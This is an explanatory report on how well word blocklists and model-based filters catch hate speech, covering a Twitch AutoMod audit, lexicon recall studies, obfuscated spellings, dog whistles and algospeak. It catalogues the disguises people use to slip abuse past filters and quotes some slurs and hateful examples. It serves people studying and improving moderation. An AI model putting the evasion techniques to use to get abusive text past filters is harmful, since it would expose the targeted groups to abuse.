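Stricter settings caught little more implicit abuse. Recall on the Implicit Hate Corpus was 5.3% at the lowest active setting and 6.4% at the highest.

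### Adding a slur to the messages AutoMod missed

Shukla and colleagues used a language model to check the missed messages for swear words, and it found none in 89.8% of them. That figure is high partly because about half of the messages checked came from ToxiGen, where hardly any statement contains profanity.

A second test is more informative because it changed only the word for the targeted group. Shukla and colleagues took 110 offensive SBIC posts that AutoMod had missed, confirmed that none contained a slur, and replaced the group's name in each post with a slur for that group. Twitch then blocked all 110.

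Adding the slur makes each post worse, so AutoMod is right to block the new version. But the original was already offensive, and AutoMod had let it through. The stereotype or joke in the post evidently affected AutoMod's decision much less than the slur did.

The researchers also tested harmless sentences. They chose 20 sensitive phrases from SBIC that weren't slurs and had OpenAI's GPT-4o use them in positive or educational sentences, such as "All LGBTQ people should live freely and authentically in their own way". AutoMod blocked 89.5% of these sentences at the middle setting and 98.5% at the maximum. Twitch's guidelines allow sensitive words when the speaker clearly means them in an empowering way.

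These rates apply only to sentences built around risky phrases, not to harmless chat in general. AutoMod blocked only 2% of ToxiGen's harmless statements, which also mention minority groups, so naming a group usually wasn't enough by itself to trigger it.

In another test, GPT-4o wrote sentences containing 50 sensitive phrases, first with normal spelling and then with six kinds of altered spelling. AutoMod blocked every sentence with normal spelling. It blocked 42% when a word was misspelled but sounded the same, 22% with a space inside the word, 20% with added punctuation, 4% when asterisks replaced some of the letters, and none with reversed words. It did better on a few notorious slurs, catching every alteration of the n-word except reversal.

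### A floor beneath AutoMod

Some messages disappeared without reaching AutoMod. Most contained specific slurs, and Shukla and colleagues suspect that Twitch removes such messages with a platform-wide list before the streamer's settings apply. They inferred this from the missing messages and couldn't see the list.

If they are right, Twitch already has a floor like the one engineers recommend, because its list works even when a streamer turns AutoMod off. With AutoMod off, the list removed 0.18% of the hateful tweets from the Implicit Hate Corpus. That test is very hard for any list, because ElSherief and colleagues had already removed known slurs.

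The list also protected some groups much more than others. It accounted for 55% of the blocked hate about sexuality and gender, but only 6% of that about disability and under 2% of the blocked misogyny. In another test, with AutoMod's filter for race and religion switched off, the list accounted for 37% of the blocked hate against Black people, 9% of that against Muslims and 6% of that against Jews. A list works best when hostility towards a group often includes one notorious word. Two spellings of the n-word appeared nearly 800 times in the removed messages.

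### What the audit means for model-based filters

The audit suggests that a trained filter can behave much like a blocklist. Shukla and colleagues couldn't look inside AutoMod, so it may combine a model with a word list. But a model can also learn to rely on slurs without a list if they are the most reliable clue in its training data. Most of the abuse that such a model misses will contain no slurs, so a blocklist will miss it too.

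Not all model-based filters behave this way. In the auditors' comparison, language models given Twitch's guidelines recognised hate much better than AutoMod. But language models can also flag too many harmless messages. *ToxiTwitch* (2026) tested two of them on chat from two Twitch channels. They caught 81–90% of the toxic messages, but only 25–37% of the messages they flagged were toxic. The paper attributes this to the models knowing too little about each channel's community, which made them oversensitive.

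The audit covers only Twitch and only English, and it mostly tested messages one at a time instead of in conversations. A language model wrote the harmless sentences, which may not resemble what people on Twitch write. Twitch may also have changed AutoMod since January 2025. Shukla and colleagues note that a parallel study of commercial moderation services found similar mistakes, which makes it less likely that the problem is specific to Twitch.

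### How often a listed word means abuse

In *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017) collected about 25,000 tweets containing a term from the Hatebase lexicon. At least three people labelled each tweet as hate speech, offensive but not hateful, or neither. A majority chose hate speech for only 5% of the tweets, and all the labellers chose it for only 1.3%.

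Another 76% of the tweets were offensive but not hateful, many because of ordinary swearing or quoted rap lyrics. About 17% were neither. Some of these were in the sample only because Hatebase included words like "charlie" and "bird", which only a few people use as slurs.

Hatebase's precision on these tweets was 5% for finding hate speech, but about 81% for finding anything offensive. A company that wants to keep swearing out of its chatbot's replies could reasonably be satisfied with such a list, but if it wants to block hate speech, 19 out of 20 matches would be mistakes. The boundary between hate speech and offensive language is also partly a matter of judgement. Davidson and colleagues noticed that their labellers tended to treat racist and homophobic words as hateful but sexist words as only offensive.

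Extra conditions can make a list far more precise. *Hate Lingo* (2018) also started from Hatebase terms but filtered the matches further. For hate aimed at individuals, it kept only tweets that mentioned another user and contained a word such as "you". Annotators judged 97.8% of a sample to be hate speech. The extra conditions lower recall, because they exclude hateful remarks that aren't addressed to anyone. Davidson and colleagues similarly recommend a smaller lexicon with higher precision over a larger one with higher recall.

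### How much abuse a lexicon catches

In *Detection of Abusive Language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019) measured the share of abusive posts in each of six datasets that contained at least one word from a lexicon of abusive words. The 2021 paper added two more datasets. Each share is the recall a blocklist using that lexicon would have on that dataset.

On average, 14.5% of the 2,500 posts examined by hand in the second paper were explicit abuse containing a word missing from the lexicon. To estimate what a longer list could achieve, the last column below adds these posts to the ones the lexicon caught, for the datasets where the figure is available.

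| Source of the posts | How the researchers chose them | Lexicon's recall | With the missing words added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia comments | Random, plus comments by blocked users | 77% | |
| Twitter (2018) | Random, plus some likely to be abusive | 76% | |
| Twitter (2019) | Searches for political phrases | 54% | 70% |
| Twitter (2016) | Searches for words linked to racism and sexism | 44% | 49% |
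| SBIC | Joke forums, hate communities, earlier datasets | 38% | 44% |
| Facebook | Pages on topics that attract abuse | 33% | 40% |

The first two rows are fairly good evidence for lists, because their posts come closest to a random sample and the lexicon caught about three quarters of the abuse. The 2019 paper suggests this may be because explicit abuse really is more common on social media, or because annotators notice it more easily. If annotators overlook implicit abuse, the lexicon's recall looks higher than it is, because that abuse isn't counted as missed.

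These datasets also cover abuse in general, including insults and obscenity, and lists might do worse on hate speech alone. ElSherief and colleagues report that only 28% of the hateful posts in a random sample from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, contained a swear word. A list that also included slurs would catch more.

A very broad list can reach high recall on hate speech, but it also flags a lot of harmless text. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) checked tweets against Hatebase combined with a list of swear words. In their test set of 946 tweets, 119 of the 134 hateful ones contained a listed word, a recall of 89%. So did 518 of the 812 harmless ones, a false positive rate of 64%. Precision was 19%.

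Both rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary tweets. Rahman and colleagues selected possibly hateful tweets with classifiers trained on older datasets, most of which came from keyword searches. Such classifiers tend to pick tweets with familiar slurs and swear words, whether or not the tweets are hateful.

### Why keyword searches inflate recall

Hate speech is rare, so a researcher who labels random posts pays mostly to label harmless ones. Searching for known slurs is much cheaper, but it leaves out the abusive posts that a blocklist would miss.

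Suppose a website has 1,000 hateful posts and 500 of them contain a word on a blocklist. The blocklist's true recall is 50%. A researcher searches the site for the same words, has people label the results, and gets a dataset with those 500 hateful posts and none of the others. On this dataset, the blocklist has a recall of 100%. Another blocklist would probably score below 100% but still above its true recall, because most lists share the best-known slurs.

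Every tweet in Davidson and colleagues' dataset matched a Hatebase term, so the dataset can show how many matches are hateful but not how much hate speech Hatebase misses. Rahman and colleagues checked four datasets built from keyword searches and found that every hateful post in them contained a listed word.

Searches for topics rather than slurs can lower measured recall instead of inflating it, as the last rows of the table suggest, because they bring in more implicit abuse than a random sample would. The Implicit Hate Corpus is the extreme case because it was built to exclude listed words. A developer can't interpret a blocklist's recall without knowing how the test data was collected.

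The same bias affects trained filters. The 2019 paper on biased datasets examined a popular Twitter dataset in which many of the sexist posts were about women as football commentators. A classifier trained on it in effect treated "football" as a blocklisted word. It flagged 70% of a random sample of new tweets containing "football" or "sport", although at most 5% were abusive.

Rahman and colleagues also found that three classifiers were worse at recognising hateful tweets without listed words. The best of them, based on Google's BERT language model, caught 55% of the hateful tweets with a listed word and 27% (four of 15) of those without. The second figure is very uncertain because it is based on so few tweets.

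The expensive solution is to label a large random sample. For *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), three annotators read each of 240,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, only 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. Publicly available hate speech detectors had an average precision of 9.4% on these tweets, compared with 40% on the usual research datasets. Average precision combines precision at different levels of recall into one score.

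Tonneau and colleagues tested trained detectors, not blocklists, but they also recorded which groups the hateful tweets attacked. Political groups were among the most common targets, accounting for 66% of the hate in German tweets. One example was "Greens are vermin". Hatebase did not list politics among the categories for its vocabulary, so a blocklist built from a lexicon like this would probably have missed most of the hate in German tweets that day.

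## Obfuscated spellings

An exact-match blocklist entry for "crap" misses the obfuscated spelling "cr@p", which people can still read easily. People who post on a platform have a motive to disguise words that the filter might block. A language model normally uses standard spelling unless a user asks for something else, so this weakness may matter less for a list that checks a chatbot's answers.

### How people alter words

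Some writers put a space, hyphen or full stop inside a word. Others replace a letter with a digit or symbol that looks like it, or with a nearly identical letter from another alphabet. People also repeat letters, leave them out, or spell a word by its sound, as in "republikan". Capital letters can add a second meaning, as in "repubLIEcans".

Chinese offers more ways to disguise a word because many characters sound alike. *Lost in Pronunciation* (Guo, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a comment that reads "This building is sheltered from the wind" but sounds much like "This idiot has gone crazy". A digit can also replace a word, as when 4 stands for "die" because the two sound similar in Chinese. Writers also split characters into their parts. For example, 加 ("add") becomes 力口, which readers can usually recognise.

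It is harder to say how often people do this. *Perturbations in the Wild* (Le, Lee et al., 2022) collected more than 600,000 respellings from 18 million sentences, but that figure counts different spellings rather than uses, and the study deliberately drew on sources likely to contain offensive text. Respelled words do seem to turn up in angrier posts. In *CRYPTEXT* (Le, Ye et al., 2023), 67% of the tweets found by searching Twitter for "democrats" were negative, compared with 87% when the search also included respellings of the word.

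Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, describe how users try to get past a chat filter. They recorded about two million chat messages in four games on Roblox, a platform popular with children. Roblox had masked part of 4.3% of the messages. The researchers then read 12,612 messages to see how 94 users behaved after the filter had masked something they wrote. These users tried altered spellings, digits in place of letters, code words and messages split over several lines, and refined their methods over time. Because the study selected people whose messages the filter had already masked, it can't show how common this behavior is among all users.

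None of these studies gives the share of abusive posts in a random sample that contain an altered spelling. A developer would need that number to work out how much recall a list loses.

Altered spelling is weak evidence of abuse. Guo and colleagues collected 500 comments with sound-alike spellings from the Chinese platform RedNote, a set designed to be half harmless. The harmless ones were mostly wordplay or typing errors. Ungless, Markl and Ross surveyed 627 British users for *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) and found that marginalised users often felt TikTok censored posts that followed its rules, which gives them a reason to disguise harmless words. Researchers who study abuse also mask swear words with asterisks in their own papers, as *The State of Profanity Obfuscation in Natural Language Processing* (2022) documents.

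### Converting text to a standard form

Normalisation undoes many of these alterations before the filter looks for matches. Suppose a list contains "crap" and someone writes "ＣＲ-@ÀP". Each step below brings the text closer to the listed word, but also makes some harmless text match a listed word.

| Step | The disguised word becomes | New false match |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unicode normalisation and lowercasing | cr-@àp | very few |
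| Removing accents | cr-@ap | Spanish "año" (year) becomes "ano" (anus) |
| Mapping look-alikes to one letter | cr-aap | "A55" becomes "ass" |
| Removing separators | craap | "classic rap" becomes "classicrap" |
| Collapsing repeated letters | crap | "boob" on the list becomes "bob" |

The Unicode standard gives every character in computer text its own number, and some characters have several versions. The wide "Ｃ" in the example, which lines up with Chinese and Japanese characters, has a different number from an ordinary "C". Unicode normalisation replaces it with the ordinary letter. This step takes little computation, and it is safe because the two versions almost always mean the same thing.

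Unicode normalisation doesn't convert a Cyrillic "а" to the Latin letter it resembles, so the filter also needs a table of look-alikes. The Unicode Consortium publishes one, mainly to help programs spot deceptive names and web addresses. It maps "m" to "rn" because the two look alike in many fonts, so a filter that used the whole table would treat "pom" as "porn". Mapping digits to letters causes similar false matches. Replacing "5" with "s" turns "A55", the name of the main road across north Wales and of a Samsung phone, into "ass".

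Removing hyphens and full stops inside a word is fairly safe, but removing spaces joins separate words, so whole-word matching can no longer rule out the "crap" in "classic rap". When text is streamed, a filter that ignores spaces also has to hold back the spaces along with the letters that might begin a term, so the held text can be longer than the longest term on the list.

A filter that collapses repeated letters in the text has to collapse them in the blocklist too. Otherwise an entry like "ass" would never match, because the text would contain only "as". But if both are collapsed, "ass" matches every "as", and "boob" matches the name "Bob". A filter can instead shorten only runs of three or more of the same letter. This would miss "craap", but it would also avoid flagging the CRAAP test, a checklist that librarians use to teach students how to judge sources.

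Le, Lee and colleagues measured how much normalisation helps a trained classifier. Look-alike letters made a BERT-based classifier miss 50–68% of the abusive texts it had previously caught, depending on the dataset. After the researchers converted accents and look-alikes to plain letters, it missed 1–6%. Misspellings got past the classifier 76–94% of the time before normalisation and still did so 78–85% of the time after it.

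### Matching words that are nearly the same

A filter can catch misspellings by also flagging words that are close to a listed word. The usual measure is edit distance, the fewest single-letter insertions, deletions or replacements that turn one word into the other. "Krap" is one edit from "crap".

So are at least 15 ordinary English words:

- replacing a letter gives trap, wrap, chap, clap, crop, crab, crag, cram and craw
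- deleting a letter gives rap and cap
- inserting a letter gives scrap, cramp, crape and craps (the dice game)

Longer words have fewer similarly spelled words. Apart from its own plural, the only common word one letter away from "idiot" is "idiom". Near matching therefore produces the most false positives for short words, and many swear words and slurs are short.

If those 15 words together make up one in every 10,000 words a chatbot writes, then by the formula for long answers, near matching on "crap" alone would wrongly stop about 3% of 300-word answers and 18% of 2,000-word answers.

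A filter can avoid these errors by applying near matching only to words that aren't in a dictionary. It would still match some names by mistake, such as that of Mike Crapo, a US senator from Idaho, whose surname is one edit away from "crap". Exempting dictionary words would also let through any disguised spelling that is a real word.

Phonetic matching compares sounds instead of letters. The best-known method, Soundex, keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and gives similar-sounding consonants the same digit. "Crap" becomes C610, and so do "crab", "creep", "carp", "curve" and "chirp". "Krap" becomes K610, so Soundex doesn't match it to "crap".

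Le, Lee and colleagues combine the two methods. They adapted Soundex to recognise look-alike characters and keep more than one letter at the start, and they accept only words that are also within a set edit distance. Keeping more letters and allowing fewer edits raises precision and lowers recall. Of the 15 neighbours of "crap", only "crab", "crop" and "crape" share its ordinary Soundex code, so requiring both kinds of match removes most of the errors but misses "krap". Some mistakes remain whatever the settings. Ye, Le and Lee (2023) point out in *NoisyHate* that the method treats "maim" and "mam" as respellings of each other.

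A spell checker can also try to recover the intended word. To test this, Ye and colleagues took toxic comments from a public collection and, in each one, replaced the word that most influenced a classifier with a respelling from real posts. They kept the 1,339 sentences in which crowd workers found the respelling natural. The table gives the share of respelled words that each checker restored.

| Spell checker | Repeated letters | Missing letters | Symbols or digits | All types |
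| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google | 70% | 75% | 32% | 76% |
| pyspellchecker | 54% | 48% | 81% | 73% |
| Bing | 41% | 53% | 43% | 63% |
| NeuSpell | 29% | 55% | 45% | 58% |

The last column overstates how well the checkers work because it includes words altered only by capital letters, which lowercasing would fix. The test also contains no harmless sentences. Ye and colleagues suggest that pyspellchecker did well because it always offers a guess, however unlikely. On ordinary text, always guessing would turn some names and new words into blocklisted ones.

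Context can help choose between candidate words. CrypText finds English words that sound like the unfamiliar word and are within a few edits of it, and a language model then scores how well each one fits the sentence. *Breaking the Cloak!* (Ma, Yu and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for Chinese. It finds candidates with a list of toxic words and a table of homophones, and a language model uses the whole sentence to decide whether the writer meant one of them. Using context should prevent many false positives, but the model makes the final decision, so the list is no longer a floor.

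### How well models read altered spellings

Trained classifiers can learn common disguises. Researchers reported in 2017 that writing "moron" as "mo.ron" cut a comment's score on Perspective API from 0.80 to 0.13. By 2022 the altered comment scored 0.86. But Perspective still did worse on spellings from real posts, recognising 67% of the respelled NoisyHate sentences compared with 81% of the originals. An exact-match blocklist that ignores case would have caught only the respelled words that differed in capitalisation alone.

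These results are now mostly of historical interest because Perspective is deprecated and platforms are turning to large language models (Chance and Chang, 2026, *Policy Over Purpose*).

*HateCheck* (2020), the standard test in English, has 3,728 short cases in 29 groups, and each group tests one ability. Several groups use altered spellings, including one with 133 hateful sentences in which two neighbouring letters are swapped, such as "I haet" followed by the name of a group. Two BERT classifiers recognised 69.9% and 58.6% of these sentences, and two commercial systems recognised 88.7% and 11.3%. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) adapted the spelling tests to Arabic and Chinese writing. Researchers still use the English set to audit current models, as in *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026).

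*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) ran HateCheck on three open language models. When the hateful sentences contained extra spaces, Llama-3 got 8% wrong, Flan-T5 25% and Mistral 33%. When digits or symbols replaced letters, the error rates were 6%, 22% and 27%. Llama-3's results look better than they are because it flagged almost anything with hostile wording, including 94% of the harmless sentences that quote hate speech to oppose it.

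There is less evidence on models built for moderation. *LionGuard 2* (2025), which presents a filter for the languages of Singapore, added random typing errors, punctuation and changes of case to a test set in Singlish, the local variety of English. The filter's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell only from 87.1 to 85.6, while that of OpenAI's moderation service fell from 64.0 to 52.2. Random noise is probably easier to read through than a disguise designed to fool a filter. Twitch's AutoMod did much worse on most of the deliberate changes that Shukla and colleagues tried. *PL-Guard* (2025) includes a test for Polish guard models, made up of 900 items with typos, scanning errors and swapped characters. *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity* (2025) found that training on pairs of plain and disguised sentences made models better at spotting disguised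 abuse without making them worse on ordinary text.

### Chinese tests

In *ToxiCloakCN*, Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared a word list with language models on the same disguised text. They took 4,582 Chinese sentences, half of them offensive, and replaced 30% of the characters in each with others that sound the same. The word list's score, an F1 averaged over offensive and harmless sentences, fell from 0.300 to 0.003, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.796 to 0.727.

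The list was bound to score badly even before the change, because Xiao and colleagues chose offensive sentences that contained listed words and preferred harmless ones that did too. The 0.003 is also hard to explain, because a list that flagged nothing would score about 0.33 on this measure. The comparison still suggests that a language model handles homophones far better than exact matching does.

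Spellings that people invent are harder for models to recognise. OpenAI's o3-mini, the best model on Guo and colleagues' RedNote comments, recognised only 54% of the offensive ones. GPT-4o recognised 44%, although 95% of the comments it flagged were offensive. Asking models to reason step by step lowered their recall, partly because they reasoned about the literal meaning, such as a building sheltered from the wind. Adding the pronunciation in Latin letters raised GPT-4o's recall to 50%. Xiao and colleagues found no benefit from this, perhaps because their substitutions were simpler.

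The most recent test, *SinoGlyphBench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), altered the appearance of characters in 980 Chinese texts by splitting them into parts or replacing those parts with similar-looking symbols from other scripts. People identified 99% of the altered characters they were shown without context. Twelve newer language models judged the texts before and after the change. The share of harmful texts they missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other texts they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7.

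For a subset of 157 texts, the table shows how often six of the models kept a correct decision when the researchers altered characters throughout each text.

| Model | Characters split into parts | Symbols from other scripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 92% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 63% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 52% | 43% |

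Some of these lost decisions wouldn't change what a filter blocks. The models chose among four labels, so moving a text from "hostile" to "abusive" counts as a loss even though a filter would block it either way. Warning the models that the text might be disguised helped only a little on average.

Altering only the words that carried the insult hurt the models' performance more than altering only the rest of the text. But altering the rest also caused errors, so unfamiliar writing seems to impair the models even when the insult is unchanged. Wang and colleagues warn against treating odd spelling as a sign of harm.

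### Text that a model writes

Nearly all of this evidence concerns text that people wrote or that researchers altered on purpose. No study seems to have measured how often chatbots produce altered spellings in ordinary use, though there are a few examples. *HateBench* (2025), which tests hate speech detectors on model-written text, includes a sentence in which GPT-4 calls women "f*cking amazing at multitasking" and another in which it spells the word out in full while insulting undocumented migrants. The asterisk looks like politeness, not an attempt to avoid a filter, and normalisation that undid it would make a list block a compliment.

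A model will also produce disguised words when a user asks for them, or when it quotes, translates or edits a post that contains them. The request or original post is then in the prompt, where a model-based filter can also check it.

To measure how many harmless answers normalisation and near matching flag, a developer could run the same blocklist twice on a large sample of a chatbot's answers, once with exact matching and once with those steps added. Reviewers would then read only the answers that the second run flagged and the first didn't. If most of these were harmless, such as answers about Welsh roads or classic rap, the extra steps would be doing more harm than good.

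Until someone publishes such a count, it makes sense to use Unicode normalisation and lowercasing on a chatbot's output, since they have almost no drawbacks. Near matching is much harder to justify there. It is easier to justify on a platform where people are trying to get past the filter, especially if a near match sends the post to a moderator instead of deleting it.

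## Coded terms and changing vocabulary

A coded term looks innocent but carries an abusive meaning for people who know it. "Cosmopolitan" means worldly to most people, but some antisemites use it to mean Jewish. Normalisation can turn "cr@p" back into "crap" with little harm because "cr@p" has no other meaning. It can't help with "cosmopolitan", which is already in its standard spelling.

Putting "cosmopolitan" on a blocklist blocks travel writing and cocktail recipes, but if the word is left off, the filter misses antisemitic posts that use it as code. A better matching rule doesn't help, because the innocent and abusive uses contain exactly the same string.

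Emoji cause the same problem. CyberWell's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), a public comment from a nonprofit that works against online antisemitism, describes an Instagram video celebrating the Holocaust. Its caption combines "6 million" with a juice box emoji, because "juice" sounds like "Jews". Adding the emoji to a blocklist would also block posts about children's lunches. A pattern that required both the number and the emoji would be far more precise, but it would miss antisemitic uses of the emoji without the number.

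### Dog whistles, algospeak and slang

A dog whistle has one meaning for the general public and another for a smaller group. The speaker wants outsiders to miss the second meaning and can deny it if anyone notices. *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an American politician saying "inner city", which some listeners understand to mean Black people. Dog whistles aren't always hateful. For example, "wonder-working power" signals to evangelical Christians that the speaker shares their faith.

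Algospeak is wording that people use to get past moderation software while still being understood by readers. *Beyond Surface Forms* (Firoozfar, Abolhasani et al., 2026) shows a TikTok search for "pornstar" that returns no results, and a post that expresses the same word with three emoji. Algospeak includes altered spellings and ordinary phrases such as "keep yourself safe", which shares the abbreviation "kys" with "kill yourself". Harassers use it, and so do vulnerable people who want to discuss sensitive subjects without a filter removing their posts.

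Slang is often used openly, but outsiders don't know it. *IYKYK* (de Kock, Talat and colleagues, 2025) studied Incels, a misogynistic forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. The post "You should gymcel to looksmaxx" is advice to exercise in order to look better. But people on the same forum also use "roping" for suicide and "going ER", after a murderer's initials, for committing a mass murder of women. Blocking all the forum's slang would stop the fitness advice along with the threats.

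### How often a listed term has its coded meaning

Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles, with more than 1,000 variant forms, from academic work, news coverage and community wikis. They warn that most of the terms also have harmless literal meanings, which may be more common than the coded ones.

In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) give a rough estimate of how often such terms are used in their coded sense. They searched for the glossary's terms in speeches from the US Congress and comments from 45 controversial Reddit forums, and found about 7 million matches. They drew 100,000 of these at random, gave GPT-4 the coded meaning of each term, and had it judge each match three times. They kept only the matches that GPT-4 judged to be coded every time, which left 16,550, or about one in six.

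The true share could be somewhat higher, because requiring three identical answers excludes some real dog whistles. It could also be lower, because when the researchers checked 400 of the remaining examples by hand, only 85% were right. Either way, a blocklist made from this glossary would have blocked mostly harmless text, even on forums chosen for being controversial. The share of coded uses in a chatbot's answers is probably much smaller.

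Ordinary abuse lexicons also contain many words with both offensive and neutral meanings. Franzese, Benamara and colleagues (2026), in *HALTT*, combined nine published lists into 21,263 entries, then removed very short words, plurals and anything without a detailed entry in Wiktionary, an online dictionary. Of the remaining 6,696 words, at least 2,503 had both kinds of meaning according to Wiktionary's labels. A small language model that read only the definitions accepted just 522, so the number depends heavily on what counts as offensive.

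Franzese and colleagues' final list has 19 words that gained an insulting meaning while keeping their ordinary one, including "snowflake", "curry" and "karen". There are probably many more such words, because the team kept only those that two language models both proposed, and repeated runs of the same model agreed on only about 20% of words.

### How a toxicity filter scored dog whistles

Mendelsohn and colleagues also tested whether dog whistles evade a trained filter, Perspective API. They took 237 hateful sentences from HateCheck, each with a gap for the name of a group, and filled the gaps with an ordinary group name, a slur or a dog whistle. This produced 7,665 sentences attacking Black people, Jews or transgender people. For all three groups, Perspective API gave the versions with dog whistles lower toxicity scores on average than the other two.

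The test exaggerates the problem in one way. Perspective estimates how toxic a reader would find a text, and a reader who doesn't know the code would see only an attack on, say, bankers. But the templates were openly hostile, and people often use dog whistles in polite sentences, which are harder to detect.

Perspective scored slurs, especially antisemitic ones, lower on average than ordinary group names, perhaps because it didn't recognise some of them as names for a group. A blocklist would have been useful, since several of those slurs have no innocent meaning.

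### How well language models recognise coded terms

Kruk and colleagues gave four language models 100 short texts, half of which contained a dog whistle. The best model, with examples in its instructions, correctly judged whether one was present 87% of the time, but defined it correctly only 74% of the time. Crowd workers scored 67% and 47%. The models did much better at an easier task, where the researchers gave them a term and its coded meaning and asked which of ten sentences used it that way. When the researchers accepted only answers that GPT-4 repeated across several attempts, its precision was 96%, but it missed more of the coded uses.

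Context matters just as much for slang. De Kock and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 to define words from Incels and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and had experts mark the answers. The model defined 44.7% of the Incels words correctly when given only the word and an explanation of in-group language, and 90.3% when given details about the forum and ten posts containing the word. With ten posts, it defined only 73.5% of the Stormfront words correctly, partly because Stormfront users rely on acronyms such as KLASP ("Klannish Loyalty a Sacred Principle"), which can't be worked out from context. Example posts can also mislead the model. "Apache" refers to a transphobic meme, but all ten sample posts were about helicopters.

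Firoozfar and colleagues tested newer models on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky, which two people had labelled by hand, and on 800 Chinese reviews from Google Maps. Of the posts, 44.8% contained coded language. They gave each model the posts with a plain prompt and again with a guide to 11 ways of disguising meaning. The table shows how often each model correctly judged whether a text contained coded language.

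| Model | English, plain prompt | English, with guide | Chinese, plain prompt | Chinese, with guide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 79% | 84% | 58% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82% | 83% | 72% | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 80% | 83% | 55% | 63% |

Without the guide, two of the models did little better on the Chinese reviews than the 51% they would have scored by answering "no" every time. The same strategy would have scored 55% in English. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), another test on Chinese reviews, also found uneven results, with no model leading on both precision and recall.

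Two simple trained classifiers reached only 68% on the English posts when tested on terms missing from their training data. A blocklist has the same weakness but more severely, since it recognises no unlisted terms.

A coded post may be abusive, or it may be a complaint about a restaurant. Firoozfar and colleagues caution that their method shouldn't trigger automatic enforcement, because it identifies how a writer hid a meaning but not whether that meaning is harmful.

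### How a list ages

A coded term usually starts in a small group and spreads. Outsiders eventually notice it, somebody adds it to a blocklist, and the people who used it switch to a new one. Blocking may speed up that switch, because a user whose post disappears learns immediately that the term no longer works.

The name Willie Horton lost its power as a coded term in Congress. Horton was a Black prisoner who had committed violent crimes while on temporary release, and a 1988 television advertisement supporting George H. W. Bush for president featured him. Mendelsohn and colleagues found that the politicians who mentioned Horton in Congress that year were very conservative on average. The average quickly became more liberal, presumably because opponents had begun citing the advertisement as an example of racism. A blocklist that added the name at that point would mostly have caught critics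 of the advertisement.

People can't disguise a term without limit, because their readers have to understand it. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) tested this with 700 examples of COVID-19 misinformation, disguised to five degrees. Stronger disguises made the text harder for language models to detect, but also harder for them to understand. The experiment used models in place of human readers, so it can't show exactly where people would lose the meaning. Still, moderators can learn a term that thousands of people understand.

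Researchers don't seem to have measured how long coded terms typically last, or how long they take to reach a blocklist. Microsoft's figure of five minutes for a new entry to take effect covers only the last step. "Jogger" became a racist code word after the shooting of Ahmaud Arbery, a Black man killed while out running in 2020. Researchers knew of it within a few years, but that is weak evidence of how quickly a moderation team that watches its own platform every day would notice such a term.

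Trained classifiers also become outdated. *Evolving Hate Speech Online* (Ali, Blackburn and Stringhini, 2025) tested an older classifier, built by Davidson and colleagues, on newer posts, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 76%. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 score for hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60, which the paper interprets as a failure to keep up with changing language.

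Much of that fall occurred simply because hateful posts were rarer in the 2022 sample. One of the 20 models labelled every post harmless, and its scores imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% in the 2017 sample to 29% in the 2022 sample. When abuse is rarer, precision falls, as in the earlier chatbot example, and so does the F1 score. GPT-4o's scores imply that its recall was about 81% in both years, while its false positive rate rose from roughly 31% to 36%.

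Their second experiment gives better evidence that new words confuse models. They replaced one word in each of 341 sentences with a recently coined word or an old word used in a new sense, keeping the meaning the same. GPT-4o changed its verdict on 9% of the sentences, and six of the 20 models did so on more than 10%.

### Finding new terms automatically

A moderation team could search for new coded terms before users report them. Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, built a system called EarShot for this purpose. It works as follows:

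1. Start with a large collection of posts and a short list of known dog whistles.
2. Convert every post into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for posts with similar meanings.
3. For each post containing a known dog whistle, find the post with the most similar vector. This second post may express the same idea in different words.
4. Extract possible dog whistles from the posts found in this way. One version asks a language model to list them. The other uses a classifier to discard harmless posts and then a standard program to pick out keywords.
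5. Have a person check the candidates before adding any to a list.

The researchers tested EarShot by giving it a fifth of the known terms and having it look for the rest. Recall is the share of the remaining terms that it found, and precision is the share of its candidates that were real coded terms.

| Posts searched | Language model: precision | Language model: recall | Keywords: precision | Keywords: recall |
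| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit, every post containing a dog whistle | 20% | 56% | 15% | 13% |
| Gab | 3% | 14% | 15% | 2% |
| Twitter | 0.9% | 60% | 10% | 1.5% |

Only the Twitter sample resembled an ordinary platform, and even there one post in seven contained a term from the glossary. A reviewer would have to read more than 100 of the language model's candidates for every real dog whistle. Using keywords would reduce that to about ten, but would find only about two of the roughly 140 terms.

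EarShot also tended to find older, better-known terms, such as "illegal aliens", and to miss newer ones, such as "jogger", although its purpose was to find new terms. It never found an emoji. It used small language models from 2023 and 2024, so a current model would probably do better.

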